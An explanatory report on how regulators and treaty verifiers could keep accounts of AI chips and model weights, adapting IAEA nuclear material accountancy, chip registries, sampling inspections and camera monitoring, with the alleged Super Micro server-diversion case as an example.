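# Accounting for AI Compute and Model Weights Across Sites

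## What does it mean to keep accounts of AI compute and model weights?

Accounts of AI compute record how many AI chips a company or state body holds, where the chips are, who controls them and what work they do. Accounts of model weights record where the copies of a trained AI model are and who can reach them. Limits on chip exports, duties on the developers of very large models, and proposed international agreements on AI all depend on such records. The operator is the company or state body that runs the chips or holds the weights. The verifier is whoever checks the operator's account, and may be a regulator, an auditor, a chip maker or another state.

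An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training and running a modern AI model. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure a holding in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. A cluster is a set of chips joined by a fast network so they can work on the same job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "cluster" only for the equipment and "data center" for the building, which may house several clusters. A site is one physical location with AI chips, usually a data center. A fleet is all the chips, across all sites, that one operator runs or one set of rules covers.

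Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive. Anyone who has the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run the model without training it again.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, may spread their chips over many sites because one site can supply only so much power. They also use chips owned by cloud providers, companies that sell the use of their data centers over a network, because renting capacity is quicker than building it. Chips cannot run a model until its weights are in their memory, so every site that serves the model needs a copy, including sites the developer does not own. Training may spread out too. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes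 that developers will be able to train one large model across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. It calls this assumption pessimistic because a verifier would then have to watch small data centers as well as large ones.

A cloud provider knows which chips are in its racks but may know little about the jobs they run, and the developer running those jobs may never have seen the chips. Baker and colleagues therefore want declarations from both the organizations that own large clusters and those that use them.

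### Measuring a holding and measuring its use

FLOP counts the arithmetic operations done, and FLOP/s measures how fast hardware can do them, much as kilometers measure distance and kilometers per hour measure speed. A warehouse of chips has a FLOP/s rate even if nobody switches them on, while a training run has a total in FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement can set its threshold in either unit. A threshold in FLOP/s applies to the hardware an operator has, while one in FLOP applies to the computation it has done.

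The formula that connects them is:

total FLOP = peak rate per chip × utilization × seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If 10,000 H100s each have a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s and run at 40% utilization, each chip does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the cluster does 4 × 10^18. Over thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the cluster does about 10^25 FLOP. Half as many chips would need sixty days to reach the same total.

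The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting that threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary. Providers may estimate the figure from their hardware or from the model's architecture, with an error of up to 30%. The example cluster does 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in the month at 30% utilization, which is below the threshold, and 1.3 × 10^25 at 50%, which is above it. Both results are within 30% of the original estimate. A verifier who has counted every chip and every day, but has only the operator's word for utilization, cannot tell whether the model is above the threshold.

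Real utilization varies. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats a Commission example in which a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours consumed 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the same formula, that is about 49% of the peak rate assumed above. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* objects more broadly that FLOP/s figures describe theoretical maximums and become harder to compare as chip designs diverge. Conversions into H100-equivalents have both problems.

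### Who wants the accounts

Export-control agencies, such as the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), want to know where chips went. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how difficult this becomes after the first sale. Some customers buy from the chip designer, others from server builders, and others through a few large distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. A US seller is responsible for what a reseller does next only if the seller has "knowledge" of an intended diversion, though it may not ignore warning signs. BIS has license applications and export filings, but these give a total of past shipments, not of the chips on a site today. BIS is also no longer concerned only with location. In November it issued a rule on remote access to chips in third countries (BIS, 2026).

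A regulator of large models can ignore most of this. The European threshold applies to the total compute used to train one model, wherever the chips were and whoever owned them. The regulator therefore needs a defensible estimate of how many chips the project used, for how long, and at what utilization. An inventory of everything else the developer owns would add little to that estimate.

Parties to an international agreement would ask for much more, because each would want assurance that the others were hiding nothing. Harack and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides forgo a deal that would benefit both because neither can trust the other to keep it. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible once there were new ways to verify missiles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*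 (2025) proposes mandatory reports of compute, with supply-chain tracking to check that the reports are complete. It argues that even a secret government program will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels.

Chips attract this attention because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that compute is physical, measurable and concentrated in few hands, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Baker and colleagues considered accounting for electricity instead, but found it a poor basis because it has so many other uses. The UN board also notes that even basic information, such as a data center's location and capacity, may be strategically sensitive, and states may resist disclosing it.

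### Inventory, custody and use

An account can record what is held (inventory), who controls it (custody), and what it is used for (use). Avellar and Grunewald divide export checks similarly. End-location verification checks whether chips remain where their authorization allows, end-user verification checks the entities that acquire or access them, and end-use verification checks what the chips are used for.

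*Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows* (Cullen, 2022), a forum post, was an early call for such records and covered the first two questions. It described "stock and flow accounting" as a likely building block of any highly secure regime for compute. A stock is what someone holds at a given moment, and a flow is what moves in or out over a period, so a verifier with records of both can calculate what should be present. Owners would declare to regulators in real time who possesses which uniquely numbered chips, and would face penalties for undeclared or unauthorized transfers. Cullen asked readers for precedents and offered several, including fissile material, firearms, automobiles and real estate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also makes the nuclear comparison and discusses a registry that would follow each chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction.

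Knowing who owns a chip does not mean knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but matched only 15% of the total to a facility. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a fuller search would locate more of the chips.

How chips are used is harder still to establish. Baker and colleagues write of "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that would allow chips to run existing models but forbid them to train large new ones. The same chips can do either without moving or changing owner, so even perfect records of inventory and custody would not reveal a violation.

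For weights, the three questions are where the copies are, who can read or move them, and who is running them. The first is much harder to answer for weights than for chips, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing when someone counts. The first trait on Cullen's list for a good precedent is that the tracked thing is a physical object.

### Four kinds of diversion

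Diversion means moving, using or copying a declared holding in a way that its authorization does not allow. The simplest form is removal, in which someone takes chips from their authorized site and sells or installs them elsewhere. Anyone who then counts the site's chips honestly and completely will find fewer than the records list.

Someone can defeat a count of machines by replacing the real ones with dummies. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Fortune (2026) reported allegations that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had left for China. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and another person using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Prosecutors say the dummies later helped to fool Commerce Department auditors,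 and Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If the allegations are true, the number of boxes and their labels matched the records, and only a test of whether the machines worked would have exposed the swap.

An operator can run undeclared work on declared chips. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip cluster described above reports every chip truthfully but spends a fifth of the cluster's running time on a training run it does not report. After 150 days, that run will have reached 10^25 FLOP. Neither a chip count nor a search of ownership records would reveal it.

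The remaining kind is an unrecorded copy of weights. An employee or an intruder copies the files to a system outside the operator's control, and the recipient can then run the model on any suitable chips. The copying doesn't change the operator's chips or its own copies of the weights.

### What a verifier would have to establish

A verifier must also look for chips that were never declared, which is a different problem from detecting the diversion of declared ones. Baker and colleagues, who adapted their scheme from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material, give the verifier two goals with two parts each. The first goal is to establish that declared uses of compute comply with the rules. The verifier checks that the operator did the work it described, and that the models, data and code involved have the required properties. The second goal is to establish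 that there are no undeclared uses. The verifier checks that the operator has accounted for all the work of its known clusters, and that no unknown clusters exist, whether inside a known data center or elsewhere.

The four claims are meant to cover every way of committing a large-scale violation, so if all four are true, none has taken place. The scheme is therefore only as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch nine in ten false descriptions of declared work but only two in ten hidden clusters, a rational violator will build a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could also combine small violations under each heading into a large one. They suggest setting a lower threshold for each check, for instance half of the overall one.

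In this scheme, removal and substitution matter mainly because the missing chips end up in an unknown cluster. The check on known clusters covers undeclared work. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem somewhat differently and treat tracking newly produced chips as a separate task. They argue that if this tracking succeeds, the search for hidden chips is necessary only once, when an agreement begins, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards.

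The scheme works least well for copied weights. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Running an existing model can take far fewer chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that checks on such use would give high confidence only if verifiers monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features built into chips, and devices that read the traffic between chips, might help by keeping weights encrypted so that only other chips with the same protections could decrypt them. However, current versions of the built-in features are probably hackable.

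## How can a ledger of chips show that some are missing?

If someone has removed chips from a site, an honest count will fall short of the records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the United Nations body that checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors look for missing uranium and plutonium in the same way, using a method called nuclear material accountancy. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a ledger of what arrives and leaves, and periodically measures everything on hand. The inspectors then independently check both the ledger and the measurements.

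### The balance

The method rests on one equation:

opening inventory + receipts − shipments − recorded losses − closing count = unaccounted-for balance

The terms before the closing count give the book inventory, the amount that should be present. Subtracting the closing count leaves what the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls "material unaccounted for". A positive remainder means that something is missing, and a negative one means that the count exceeds the book inventory. The closing count of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so if the operator counts ten items too many in June, June's balance is ten too low and the next one is ten too high. Such errors cancel when balances are added over several periods, but a real loss remains, so it helps that the IAEA also tracks a cumulative figure.

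Each balance covers a defined area, called a material balance area, for which the operator can determine the quantity in every transfer in or out and can take a full inventory when necessary. A key measurement point is a place where the material appears in a measurable form, such as an entrance, an exit or a store. In a data center, the balance area might be the building, with key measurement points at the loading dock, in the server halls and in the spare-parts room. It could also be one hall or a whole fleet, and the choice affects what the balance can show.

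Here is a year's ledger for an imaginary data center:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 10,000 |
| Received | +2,000 |
| Shipped to other sites | −500 |
| Failed and returned to the maker | −45 |
| Expected at year's end | 11,455 |
| Closing count | 11,415 |
| Unaccounted-for balance | 40 |

The figure of 45 failures uses a rate that Avellar and Grunewald take from Cui and colleagues' study of Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Staff there replaced about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 chips a year. Because that is fewer than five chips, the rate is only a rough guide to other fleets.

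An operator could exploit that roughness by selling the 40 missing chips and recording them as failures. The ledger would then have 85 failures and an unaccounted-for balance of zero. A verifier might find 85 failures suspicious but could not rule out a bad batch or a hot server hall. The IAEA lists overstated shipments and discards as concealment methods. The verifier can check with the maker, which should have the serial number of every chip returned to it. If the maker received only 45, the other 40 entries are false.

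### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material rather than trying to detect the loss of every gram. This is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% of which is the isotope uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

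Inspectors also have to notice a loss in time to act on it, so the IAEA sets a timeliness goal for how soon after a diversion they should detect it. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the goal was one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Longer goals could apply in states where the agency had concluded that there was no undeclared material.

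These goals roughly follow the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The estimate is one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, and seven to ten days for plutonium metal. A state that started with plutonium metal could therefore finish the parts before a monthly inspection found anything missing.

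### Bulk and item accounting

Much nuclear material is in bulk form, meaning powder, liquid, gas or many small pieces without individual identities. An operator has to weigh and sample it, and each measurement has some error. Some material also sticks to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. A bulk balance is therefore almost never exactly zero, even when nobody has taken anything. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% in the balance of a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, and 25% at a separate waste store.

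Even a small percentage error matters at a large plant. If a plant separates 800 kg of plutonium between two counts, and the 1% applies to that amount, the standard deviation of the balance is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. In 2001 the IAEA usually allowed a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. To meet that limit, inspectors would have to disregard any remainder below about 13 kg, or 1.645 standard deviations. If someone took 8 kg, the remainder would exceed 13 kg only about one time in four, so a thief who knew the size of the error could expect to escape detection. To catch the theft nine times in ten, the agency's "high" detection level, inspectors would need a new balance after about every 270 kg.

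Material in item form is made up of individually identifiable units, such as a reactor's fuel assemblies. In an area that holds material in this form, the amount unaccounted for should be zero. Any other result indicates a problem, which may be only a bookkeeping mistake, and IAEA rules call for investigating it.

Chips are items with serial numbers, so the verifier can ask what happened to each of the 40 missing chips in the example. To identify them, the verifier must compare lists of serial numbers and not only totals. If the 11,415 chips counted include ten that are not in the ledger, then 50 of the listed chips are missing. An operator could also borrow 40 chips from another site on the day of the inspection, another method on the IAEA's list. The total would then be correct even though 40 of the serial numbers would not match.

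This advantage disappears if the identities are unreliable. The IAEA treats fuel pellets as bulk material when they have no individual identities, even though they are solid objects. Similarly, a verifier who cannot trust the serial numbers on chips, because someone may have moved the stickers or built dummies, can only count the items.

### A registry from fabrication to scrapping

A site's ledger needs to be checked against outside records. A chip registry could supply them. It would record each chip's identity, owner and authorized location, and the parties would update it at every transfer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry of serial numbers and owners. They would like it to include re-exports from third countries, but acknowledge that some resellers and foreign governments may not cooperate.

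A complete registry would start at the factory and end when someone destroys the chip. The IAEA's categories of inventory change, carried over to chips, suggest a division of work like this:

| Event | Who records it | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Chip maker | Factory output, including rejects |
| Assembly into a server | Server builder | Maker's shipment to the builder |
| Sale or export | Seller | Buyer's receipt and the export filing |
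| Arrival at a data center | Operator | Seller's shipment and the carrier's delivery record |
| Move to another site | Sending site | Receiving site's log |
| Failure and return | Operator | Maker's receipt |
| Scrapping | Recycler | Statement by a witness to the destruction |

Assembly complicates the record because a builder may receive eight chips and ship one server, so the buyer's receipt will be for one machine. When an operator combines or splits batches of nuclear material, accountants make simultaneous entries that reduce one batch and increase another, so the total for the area stays the same. A chip registry would likewise need to link each server to the chips inside it, or someone could take a chip out of a server without changing any entry.

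Failed chips are another weak point, because a failed chip in storage may still be repairable. The IAEA has a category called retained waste for material that the operator stores but considers unrecoverable for the time being. This material leaves the area's inventory but remains under safeguards. A registry could treat failed chips the same way until a witness confirms their destruction.

The IAEA checks transfers by comparing each report of a shipment with the report of its receipt, a procedure called transit matching. Twice a year it sends states a statement of the shipments and receipts it could not match. The comparison reveals losses that a site's own ledger cannot. Suppose a seller ships 2,000 chips to the data center in the example, but only 1,960 arrive. If the data center honestly records receiving 1,960, its balance will close at zero, and the loss of the other 40 will show up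 only when someone compares its log with the seller's. The nuclear term for such a gap is a shipper/receiver difference.

Avellar and Grunewald describe the documents that would allow this comparison for exports, including carrier tracking data, air waybills, bills of lading and warehouse receiving reports. They rate document checks as low in effectiveness because people can forge papers and companies can hide behind obscure ownership structures. Matching also fails if the shipper and receiver agree to report the same false information. It would help to record how each party got its information. In nuclear accounts, a code marks whether an operator measured a batch itself or copied the figure from a label. A chip registry could similarly mark whether someone read the serial number on the chip or copied it from a packing list.

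Little of this exists today. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US recordkeeping rules do not generally require exporters or their customers to keep inventory logs. The exception is specially authorized facilities called Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep such logs and report twice a year.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers possible AI equivalents for 24 of the agency's tools. One is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", modeled on the itemized list that states give the IAEA for each balance area. It would cover the chips in a data center along with processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand it, but Avellar and Grunewald include their registry among measures that could be in place in about a year. Both assessments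 can be right, since BIS can already attach conditions to exports. A national registry could therefore come first, though other states would have little reason to accept its contents on trust.

### The opening inventory

The balance equation can show only what has changed since the first count. If the operator in the example had 10,500 chips at the start but declared 10,000, it could keep the other 500 in another building and every later balance would still close at zero.

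States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must initially declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, which checks whether the declaration is correct and complete. The history of these baselines, and of the nuclear powers' own accounts, suggests that they are difficult to establish. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, an article on reconstructing past production, reports that in 2009 the United States had 2.4 tons less plutonium than its records implied. It is unclear whether the missing plutonium ever existed. About two thirds of the difference dates from before the late 1960s, when measurements and reactor calculations were less accurate. The estimate of plutonium that had gone into waste rose from 3.4 tons in 1996 to 12.7 tons in later assessments. British officials found that many early records no longer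 existed and some surviving figures had no units.

Those two countries were trying to understand their own stocks, but when South Africa joined the treaty after giving up its weapons, the IAEA had to check another country's. South Africa gave inspectors thousands of pages of records, but nobody knew exactly how much uranium-235 remained in the enrichment waste. As a result, the amount that should have been in the highly enriched product was uncertain by 526 kg, or about 21 significant quantities. South Africa put the actual discrepancy at less than a fifth of that. In 1993 the agency concluded that the declaration was consistent with the plant's history, but it could not strictly exclude extra production. It took several more years of measuring waste before inspectors stated that the highly enriched uranium was fully accounted for.

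In 1992, North Korea falsely declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990. The plutonium it showed inspectors contained 2.4% plutonium-240. Waste from the same process should have had the same proportion, but samples had about 2.25%. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium, but could not work out the full history.

A baseline for chips would be easier in some respects. Most AI chips are only a few years old, and a few makers assign their serial numbers. A verifier could add up the opening declarations and compare the total with what the makers produced. But computing leaves no physical trace comparable to reprocessing waste that an inspector could analyze after finding a gap. The inspector would have to search sales records, which become less reliable once chips pass through small resellers, and some chips would remain without a known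 owner.

### How many missing chips would matter?

The 40 missing chips would be serious if 40 chips could do something dangerous. For a rule about training large models, one can define a significant quantity of chips by rearranging the formula for total FLOP:

significant quantity = FLOP needed ÷ (peak rate per chip × utilization × seconds available)

Take the same H100s as before, with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilization, and use the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP as the amount needed. The answer depends on how long the diverter is willing to wait. It also falls as researchers find algorithms that train an equally capable model with fewer operations:

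| Time available | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | If a quarter as much is enough | If a sixteenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,600 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 90 days | 3,200 | 800 | 200 |
| One year | 790 | 200 | 50 |

In this example, the 40 chips would take about twenty years to supply the compute required today, so they are a twentieth of the one-year significant quantity. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the requirement would fall to the level in the last column after four years, and the same 40 chips would be four fifths of a significant quantity. Faster chips would further reduce the number of chips in a significant quantity.

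The IAEA's figure for plutonium was 8 kg in 2001 and still 8 kg in 2022, because better software does not reduce the amount of plutonium that a bomb needs. An agreement on AI would have to revise its figure regularly, or express it in a way that adjusts for progress. Verifiers should also be reluctant to write off small losses. A training run does not use up the chips, so 40 chips that vanish this year may still work by the time 40 chips matter more.

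The significant quantity also depends on what the rule is for. If the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, the quantity falls as algorithms improve. It could rise if the aim is to stop a rival from matching the leading developers, because the leaders' training runs may grow faster than algorithms improve. Someone with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run the model. An export-control agency might care about even one chip in the wrong country.

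For chips, the closest equivalent of conversion time is the time needed to train a model. Ten thousand chips taken at once could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, so an annual count would find the loss too late. Eight hundred would need about a year. The IAEA similarly distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which small thefts add up to a significant quantity. It uses interim checks to detect abrupt diversion and the full balance to detect protracted diversion. A data center could run frequent, rough checks for missing rows of servers and a slower, complete count for losses like the 40.

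### Resolving a discrepancy

The IAEA uses the term "discrepancy" for an inconsistency within the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe. The agency first looks for an innocent explanation, and may conclude that material is missing if it finds none. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA classed a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly, meaning a sign that diversion might have occurred. The 2022 edition refers to a "significant inventory difference" instead.

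Suppose the operator looks into the 40 serial numbers and finds 12 of the chips in a storeroom that the counters missed. Nine had failed and gone back to the maker, but nobody had recorded the returns in the ledger. Another 15 had gone to a second site. The verifier should confirm each explanation with evidence from outside the operator's ledger, by visiting the storeroom and checking the records of the maker and the second site. The operator then corrects the ledger. Under IAEA rules, each correction must identify the entry it changes, so that an inspector can see what the operator first reported.

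That leaves four chips. The case should stay open, with their serial numbers marked in the registry. If one of them later turns up in a repair shop or in another company's inventory, the verifier can ask where it came from.

False alarms will be common even without measurement error, because people make mistakes with long lists. If counters misread one serial number in a thousand, a count of 11,415 chips will produce about 11 false discrepancies. These are often easy to recognize, because a misread number makes one chip appear to be missing and adds an unknown chip with a very similar number. Inspectors can reduce the false-alarm rate for chips by scanning again and correcting the records, whereas the rate for bulk material depends on where they set their statistical threshold.

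A verifier may still want to ignore very small differences. In transit matching, the IAEA leaves out unmatched amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity (16 grams for plutonium). With a significant quantity of 800 chips, the same fraction would be one or two chips, so almost every missing chip would deserve at least a query, though this can be just an email to the maker.

Between counts, IAEA inspectors use seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, meaning they can show that nobody has moved or replaced what they last verified. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, the operator or state must normally tell the agency by the fastest means available. The agency then verifies the material again, because the failure alone does not prove that anything is missing. Similarly, if a camera failed over a weekend in a hall with 2,000 chips, the verifier could stop all movements out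 of that hall and check its chips again, without recounting the rest of the building.

An operator may refuse to let inspectors in, or be unable to produce the records they need. The IAEA lists denial of access as a possible anomaly, along with tampering and the failure to meet a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason". An operator therefore cannot close a case on the grounds that its records are lost. Avellar and Grunewald likewise recommend investigating any suspected violation and taking enforcement action if it is confirmed.

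## How can an inspector confirm that the recorded chips are really there?

A good ledger lists the serial numbers an inspector should look for. The inspector still has to confirm that each number belongs to a genuine, working chip at the recorded site. Reading a label takes seconds but proves little about the machine under it. A chip can prove its identity with a built-in key, but only when it has power and a connection.

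Avellar and Grunewald compare several of these checks. They rate on-site inspections, requests to send back named chips, and locating chips by signal delay as highly effective, and video inspections as moderately effective. Someone could evade any single check, so they recommend using several together.

### Counting chips on site

Before a visit, the operator sends the inspector the export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the arrival records and the names of the staff who will act as guides. At the site, the inspector checks the guides' credentials against those names and compares the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the list. The inspector also tests whether the equipment works and examines the labels for signs of tampering. Photographs marked with the time and place go into a database with a report on any discrepancies.

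An inspector without a list can still notice a very large shortage. Avellar and Grunewald point out that if a customer has bought a huge number of chips that its building could not hold, there has probably been a violation. An inspector can also check the power supply. If each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, needs 1.5 kilowatts, then 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts, so a site with a 5-megawatt supply cannot be running them all.

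Visits take a lot of labor, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not fully meet its needs. They propose reserving visits for high-risk exports and letting BIS accredit private auditors, a system that does not yet exist. International inspectors would also need the consent of the state under suspicion to inspect its data centers, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

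Even an accurate count shows only what was there that day. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who reportedly set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed 2,400 AI chips in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Surprise visits make this harder because the operator has to keep the chips in place for longer. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes a US bill on tracking exported chips because it calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound however the law defines "periodic."

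### How many chips to check

Testing every chip at a large site could take weeks, so inspectors check a random sample. Nuclear inspectors use a standard approximation to decide how large it should be:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of chips in the records, d is the number that are missing or fake, and n is the number to check. The inspector chooses β, the acceptable chance that the sample will include none of the missing or fake chips.

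If the inspector checks n of the N chips at random, the chance of missing a particular fake is 1 − n/N, and the chance of missing all d fakes is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this second chance equal to β and solving for n gives the rule. The true chance is slightly lower, so in the examples below the rule gives a sample one or two chips larger than necessary.

Suppose the records list 10,000 chips, the inspector accepts a 5% chance of missing every fake, and each check takes five minutes:

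| Missing or fake chips | Chips to check | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 295 | 25 |
| 10 | 2,590 | 216 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 792 |

One person could check for a shortage of 100 chips in about three working days, but checking for a shortage of ten would take more than five weeks. Whether sampling saves work therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. If the significant quantity is 800 chips, as in the earlier example of a year-long training run, a sample of 38 is enough. An export agency that cares about every chip would have to check almost all of them.

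The way chips are packed into servers can make a sample less reliable. Many servers hold eight chips, so an inspector might open 37 servers and check all 296 chips inside. But if the 100 fakes fill twelve or thirteen whole servers, the inspector will miss all of them about two times in three. Checking one chip in each of 295 servers brings the risk below 5%, but requires opening many more servers. The inspector should also choose the sample after the operator has submitted its list, and name each chip only on reaching its rack.

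The rule works only if the inspector recognizes every fake in the sample. If the test detects only half of the fakes, the inspector must check 590 chips instead of 295 to find a shortage of 100. If it detects none, the inspector will miss the shortage even after checking every chip.

### The Super Micro case

The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case were a way to defeat that test. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a March 2026 press release from the US Department of Justice, describes the alleged scheme. A Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. Many of the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. At least $510 million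 worth allegedly reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

The server maker audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants showed its compliance team the non-working replicas, then relabeled some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates that inspection to December 2025. It adds that the maker's compliance staff had put shipments on hold as Company-1's orders grew, and that two defendants worked to lift the holds. One of them allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it seem Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

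If the warehouse held only replicas, switching on one randomly chosen server would have exposed the scheme. This test is harder in a warehouse than in a data center, because there is an innocent reason for boxed servers to be off. An inspector would need to bring test equipment and find a strong enough power supply, or insist on seeing the servers again after installation, so it would have been easier to check the leases with the landlords.

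The case is still open. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, remains a fugitive. The court had planned to try Liaw in November, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial was postponed to March 2027. Other coverage does not confirm the new date.

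The charges against Liaw and Chang are still allegations, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

### Cameras and guided video

Fixed cameras let an inspector watch a site between visits. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings for this purpose, and a United Nations commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar arrangement for data centers.

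Each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate so that the inspector could confirm which device the footage came from, and would record the time and place with the footage. Each camera would also be in view of another, which would film anyone who covered or moved it. During live sessions, the inspector would ask staff to do unscripted tasks.

The main expense and intrusion come when the cameras are installed. After that, inspectors can watch from their offices. However, cameras that meet the IAEA's standard are not sold commercially, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best commercial model they found records time and place as the scheme requires.

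An operator might replace the live picture with a fake one generated by AI. To make this harder, the inspector could add laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors already combine with cameras to detect movement across an invisible boundary around guarded items. The operator would then have to fool independent systems at the same time. But even a genuine picture doesn't show the chips inside the servers. At the failure rate used in the sample ledger, staff at a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so they would often have good reason to open a server, and a theft could look just like a repair on camera.

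Where fixed cameras are impractical, a staff member can carry a camera through the building while the inspector gives directions. The inspector might ask to see the outside of the building, then a particular rack, and then the serial number on a chip inside one of its servers. The inspector can also make up a code during the session and ask the staff member to hold it up, which helps show that the video is live. The camera should also add a signed record of time and place, so that anyone faking the tour would have to forge that record without interrupting the session.

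A remote guided tour saves travel, but the inspector must rely on the operator's employee to handle and examine the hardware. The inspector can't feel whether a label is loose or plug in a test device. A convincing replica might therefore pass unless the inspector also gets cryptographic proof of identity from the chip.

### Asking for chips back

An inspector can also ask the operator to send in chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS choose serial numbers at random from a chip registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that each chip was genuine and return it. A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or a visit.

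Without the short deadline, an operator might retrieve a chip from another country. Two days can be enough for air freight within a region, so the proposal would also require an established carrier, such as FedEx or DHL, to reduce the risk that someone ships the chip from an unauthorized place. The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

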